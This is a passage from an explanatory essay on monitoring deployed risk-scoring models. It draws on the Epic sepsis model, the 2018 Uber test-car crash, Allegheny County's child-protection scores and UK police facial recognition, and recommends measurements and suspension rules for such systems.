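Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient fell ill. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) add in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the original model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so a high score could partly reflect a suspicion the doctor already had.

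Nobody has counted the patients harmed. Doctors recognise many cases of sepsis without software, so a missed alert isn't always a missed diagnosis. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. Staff also had to check eight or nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

A hospital could have discovered the low catch rate within weeks. With 100 sepsis patients, the standard error of a 33% catch rate is about 5 percentage points. Michigan recorded 1,345 cases in four months during the later study, so 100 cases took about nine days. Each hospital needed its own check because results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from earlier evaluations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than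 chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own records. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
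| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients left out for lack of a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version of the sepsis model performed better than the old one at every site. When both versions caught the same share of sepsis cases, only 7% to 14% of the patients the old version flagged had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

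The new scores still can't be read as percentages. Every flagged patient at Emory had reached a score of at least 37, yet only 25% had sepsis, and the other three sites show a similar gap. This may be partly because a patient scored every 15 minutes has many chances to cross the threshold. Alert thresholds also differ by site, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth.

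The last row of the table matters as much as the first. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis before they had one. Wong and colleagues left these patients out. Counting them as misses would lower Michigan's catch rate from 60% to 42%.

### A test car and a changing label

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in that time.

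| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight ahead in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight ahead in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
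| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software treated each label as settled, although it was only the best guess at that moment. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but whenever her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. A new "bicycle" had no history, so the software predicted either that it would stay still or that it would follow the lane like other bicycles.

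A system that considered several possible labels at once could have kept one record of her movement for all of them. Her positions would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane, whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something unknown. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes.

An earlier prediction could have given the car enough room to stop. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, based on the NTSB's speed readings. It needed about 42 metres to stop if the brakes came on as fast as the software's limits allowed and then stayed at the software's maximum. At 1.2 seconds before the crash, it had only about 22 metres left.

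A probability could also have justified slowing down while the software's prediction was still uncertain. Slowing down for an object that turns out to be harmless delays the trip by a few seconds, while failing to slow down for a pedestrian can kill her. Because the second mistake is so much worse, even a small chance that she was crossing was reason enough to slow down.

Probabilities over the labels would not have fixed the rest of the design:

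- The software had no plan for people crossing away from a crosswalk. If none of the possible labels comes with a crossing path, averaging over them doesn't produce one.
- Once the software recognised an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. The operator got no alert when the delay began.
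- If full braking within the software's limits couldn't prevent a crash, the software slowed the car only gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.
- The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds.
- Uber's system switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

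Discarding the history probably took away the software's best chance of avoiding the crash, but any of several other safeguards might have saved her.

Uber had plenty of data in which to find the fault, because its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Engineers could have counted how often a single object changed label and compared each predicted path with the object's position a second later, without anyone labeling data by hand. Uber could also have reviewed videos of its operators, but the NTSB found that it rarely did.

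### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a score to help its child-protection hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. Two models estimate the chance that a child will be removed from home and the chance of another call about the child. The software converts each estimate to a rank from 1 to 20 and shows the highest rank for any child in the household. A score of 20 means that a child's estimated risk is in about the top 5%, but staff can't tell from the score how large that risk is.

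If a child's rank for removal from home is 18 or more, staff also see a "mandatory" label and need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

A fault in the database queries turned some of the inputs into zeros, so staff saw wrong scores. Most were close to the correct ones, but a few were far off. The same fault would be serious in the sepsis hospital, because if the software received every lactate reading as zero, the estimate for the patient at 40% would drop to 10% and she would lose her flag.

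*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used the fault as a natural experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the decisions staff made between August 2016 and December 2017.

| What staff saw | Share of cases investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
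| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. They investigated cases that should have been labeled "mandatory" about equally often whatever score they saw. They were worse at noticing when a score was too high, and showed a clear difference only at the top of the scale.

The harm is hard to measure. Some families probably went through an investigation because of a mistaken label, but staff investigated about 45% of cases overall, so they would have investigated many of these families anyway. Among investigated cases with scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. That suggests staff had chosen well, but nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases staff turned down.

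The researchers credit the result partly to the staff's access to the original records, which still held the correct information. Staff had also learned the job before the score existed. People hired later might depend on the score more, so the study is weak evidence that human review will keep working as experienced staff leave.

The county could have found the fault by recalculating a sample of scores each night from the full records, or by counting zeros in each input. Staff decided to investigate about 30% of the cases shown with the lowest scores, and a supervisor who looked into some of these cases could also have found the missing information.

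### Face matches and the police threshold

British police can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory. The software scores how similar the suspect's face is to the face in each custody photograph and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. Official guidance treats a returned photograph as a lead that needs other evidence to prove identity.

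The chance that two photographs show the same person depends on more than their similarity score, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance. It also depends on whether the suspect is in the database, and on how often the software finds a lookalike when the suspect isn't. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports the laboratory's rates for such false matches as 5.5% for black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

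The next table applies two of these rates to invented searches, assuming that the software finds the right face 99% of the time when it is there. The table counts one returned face per search.

| Share of suspects in the database | Wrong matches, black suspects | Wrong matches, white suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 33% | 0.4% |

An officer who sees the same similarity score in two cases could be looking at very different chances of error.

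Police leaders knew about the differences more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold after the laboratory reported the differences in September 2024. The higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

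The forces had a point, since a missed match can leave a dangerous suspect unidentified. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads they lost, because a possible match may be the wrong person. To compare the thresholds, the council needed to know how many of the lost matches were right and how much the wrong ones harmed the people concerned. The published accounts give neither. Police Scotland's experience suggests that useful results can be rare. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counts 81 positive results from 4,006 searches, though these include searches of a second database.

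The Home Office relied on human review to catch wrong facial recognition matches. Inspectors who examined that review in 2026 found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and some made too few further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the match and took inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

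By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. Forces could have seen the problem earlier by recording the outcome of every returned match and comparing how often matches were wrong in each group. Outsiders couldn't do this for them. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

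### What to monitor

Five measurements would have revealed most of these problems. Some require outcomes, which may take weeks or months to arrive, while others are available the same day.

| Measurement | What to compare | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Observed against expected outcomes | The number of cases and the sum of the estimates | Once outcomes are known |
| Alert volume | Today's alerts and the usual number | Same day |
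| Overrides | How often staff reject an alert, or act without one | Within days |
| Abstention rate by group | The share of each group with no score or answer | Same day |
| Performance near the threshold | Outcomes just above and just below it | Once outcomes are known |

#### Observed against expected outcomes

Suppose the sepsis hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and its estimates add up to 100 cases. If the model is calibrated, the typical chance error in the monthly total is

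√(Σ *p*(1 − *p*)),

where the sum runs over the patients. For the mix of estimates in the first section, this comes to about 9. A month with 110 cases is therefore unremarkable, but one with 130 needs an explanation. The hospital should also make the comparison for separate wards and levels of risk.

This measurement works only if the score is a real probability. An organisation whose score is only a rank or a similarity can instead track how often cases at each score level turn out positive, and look for changes in that rate.

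#### Alert volume

The hospital expects about 220 flags a month, or seven a day. If the lactate readings all turned into zeros, no patient could score above 10% and the flags would stop. Staff could easily mistake that for a quiet day, but if they counted the flags, they would find the fault long before it showed up in patient outcomes.

Even if the number of alerts stays steady, the software might be flagging the wrong patients. A high number can also be a problem in itself. At the four American health systems, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

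#### Overrides

The hospital should record, with a short reason, each time staff override the model by rejecting an alert or by treating a patient it didn't flag. In Allegheny County, most of the evidence that scores were too low came from the second kind of override.

The rate at which staff reject alerts is harder to interpret than their reasons for rejecting them. Staff may reject more alerts because the model has got worse, or because they are tired of alerts. A rate near zero may mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A reviewer can find out which explanation is right by reading a random sample of cases, including some in which staff agreed with the software.

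#### Abstention by group

A model's published accuracy usually covers only the cases it scored. Allegheny's software gave no score for 7.5% of referrals, and the revised Epic model gave none in time for up to 30% of sepsis patients. A hospital should count the patients who got no score in time, separately for each patient group, and track their outcomes too.

#### Performance near the threshold

Errors close to the threshold are the most likely to change a decision. In the sepsis hospital, 300 patients a month have estimates of 10% or 20%, on either side of the 15% threshold. If the estimates are accurate, about 42 of these patients should develop sepsis, with between 30 and 54 in most months. The hospital should also check the two groups separately, because if patients at 10% develop sepsis as often as those at 20%, the threshold divides patients who have the same risk.

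### When an alert changes the outcome

A monitoring team can mistake accurate risk estimates for inflated ones when the model's warnings lead to effective treatment. Suppose 120 patients each have a 20% risk of sepsis, so 24 would fall ill without treatment. The model flags them all, and early antibiotics prevent half of the cases. The team then sees 12 cases, or 10%, and wrongly concludes that the estimates are twice as high as they should be.

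Recalibrating the model on these outcomes lowers the patients' estimated risk to 10%, which is below the threshold. The model then stops flagging them, so they don't get early treatment, and the 12 cases that treatment would have prevented occur. The doctor needed to know the risk without treatment, and the original estimate of 20% was right.

Alerts can also raise the observed frequency of sepsis. The definition that Wong and colleagues used requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, and she will then count as a sepsis case. If this happened to 12 of the 120 patients, the observed frequency would return to 20%, and the model would look perfectly calibrated because two errors had cancelled out.

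Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of bias may have inflated the model's measured accuracy, but they point out that sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The unchanged rates are only moderately reassuring, since prevented cases and extra diagnoses could offset each other. The bias could also favour the new version in the comparison, because only its alerts reached the doctors.

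In other settings, the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Allegheny County learns what an investigator would find only when it sends one, and police can confirm or reject a match only if they follow it up. If a model directs attention towards certain families or suspects, investigators will also collect more evidence about them.

No single method solves this, but several reduce it:

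1. Before launch, run the model silently, with nobody seeing its scores, and compare them with the outcomes. This gives the cleanest test.
2. After launch, record what treatment each patient received and when, so that analysts can separate the patients whose care the alert could have changed.
3. Have doctors who can't see the scores review a sample of records and decide who really had sepsis.
4. Where a closer look does little harm, give one to a random sample of cases that the model ranked low. A child-protection agency could have a second person review some of the calls that staff turned down.

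Running a model silently gets harder once people depend on it. The four health systems couldn't test both versions silently because their staff already relied on the alerts.

### Who can suspend the score

A named person in the organisation that uses a score should have the power to suspend it without the vendor's permission. That person should be responsible for the people the score affects. For a hospital's sepsis score, this could be the doctor in charge of sepsis care, with a deputy for nights and weekends. Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) quotes one of the Michigan researchers calling for models that hospitals can easily test and turn off. Front-line staff should be free to disregard a score in a single case and to ask for its suspension.

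In the police case, the forces that wanted more leads persuaded the council to undo an increase in the threshold that it had made because of bias. Before use resumes, someone who doesn't depend on the number of alerts should therefore have to see figures for both kinds of error and agree. Essex Police set a better example when it paused its live facial recognition over possible inaccuracy and bias before the regulator's audit, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports. The British government now also plans an independent watchdog for such technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

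The organisation should write down in advance what triggers a suspension, because without a rule people tend to explain away each bad month. The sepsis hospital might choose a day with no flags, or two months in a row with more than 118 cases when the estimates predicted 100.

An organization that switches off an unreliable model needs something to fall back on. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it, so the only remaining protection was an operator who wasn't watching the road. A hospital that suspends its sepsis score should return to a checklist that nurses still know how to use. If the score still ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, the hospital can hide only the probabilities and have a nurse visit the patients at the top of the list until the model is recalibrated.
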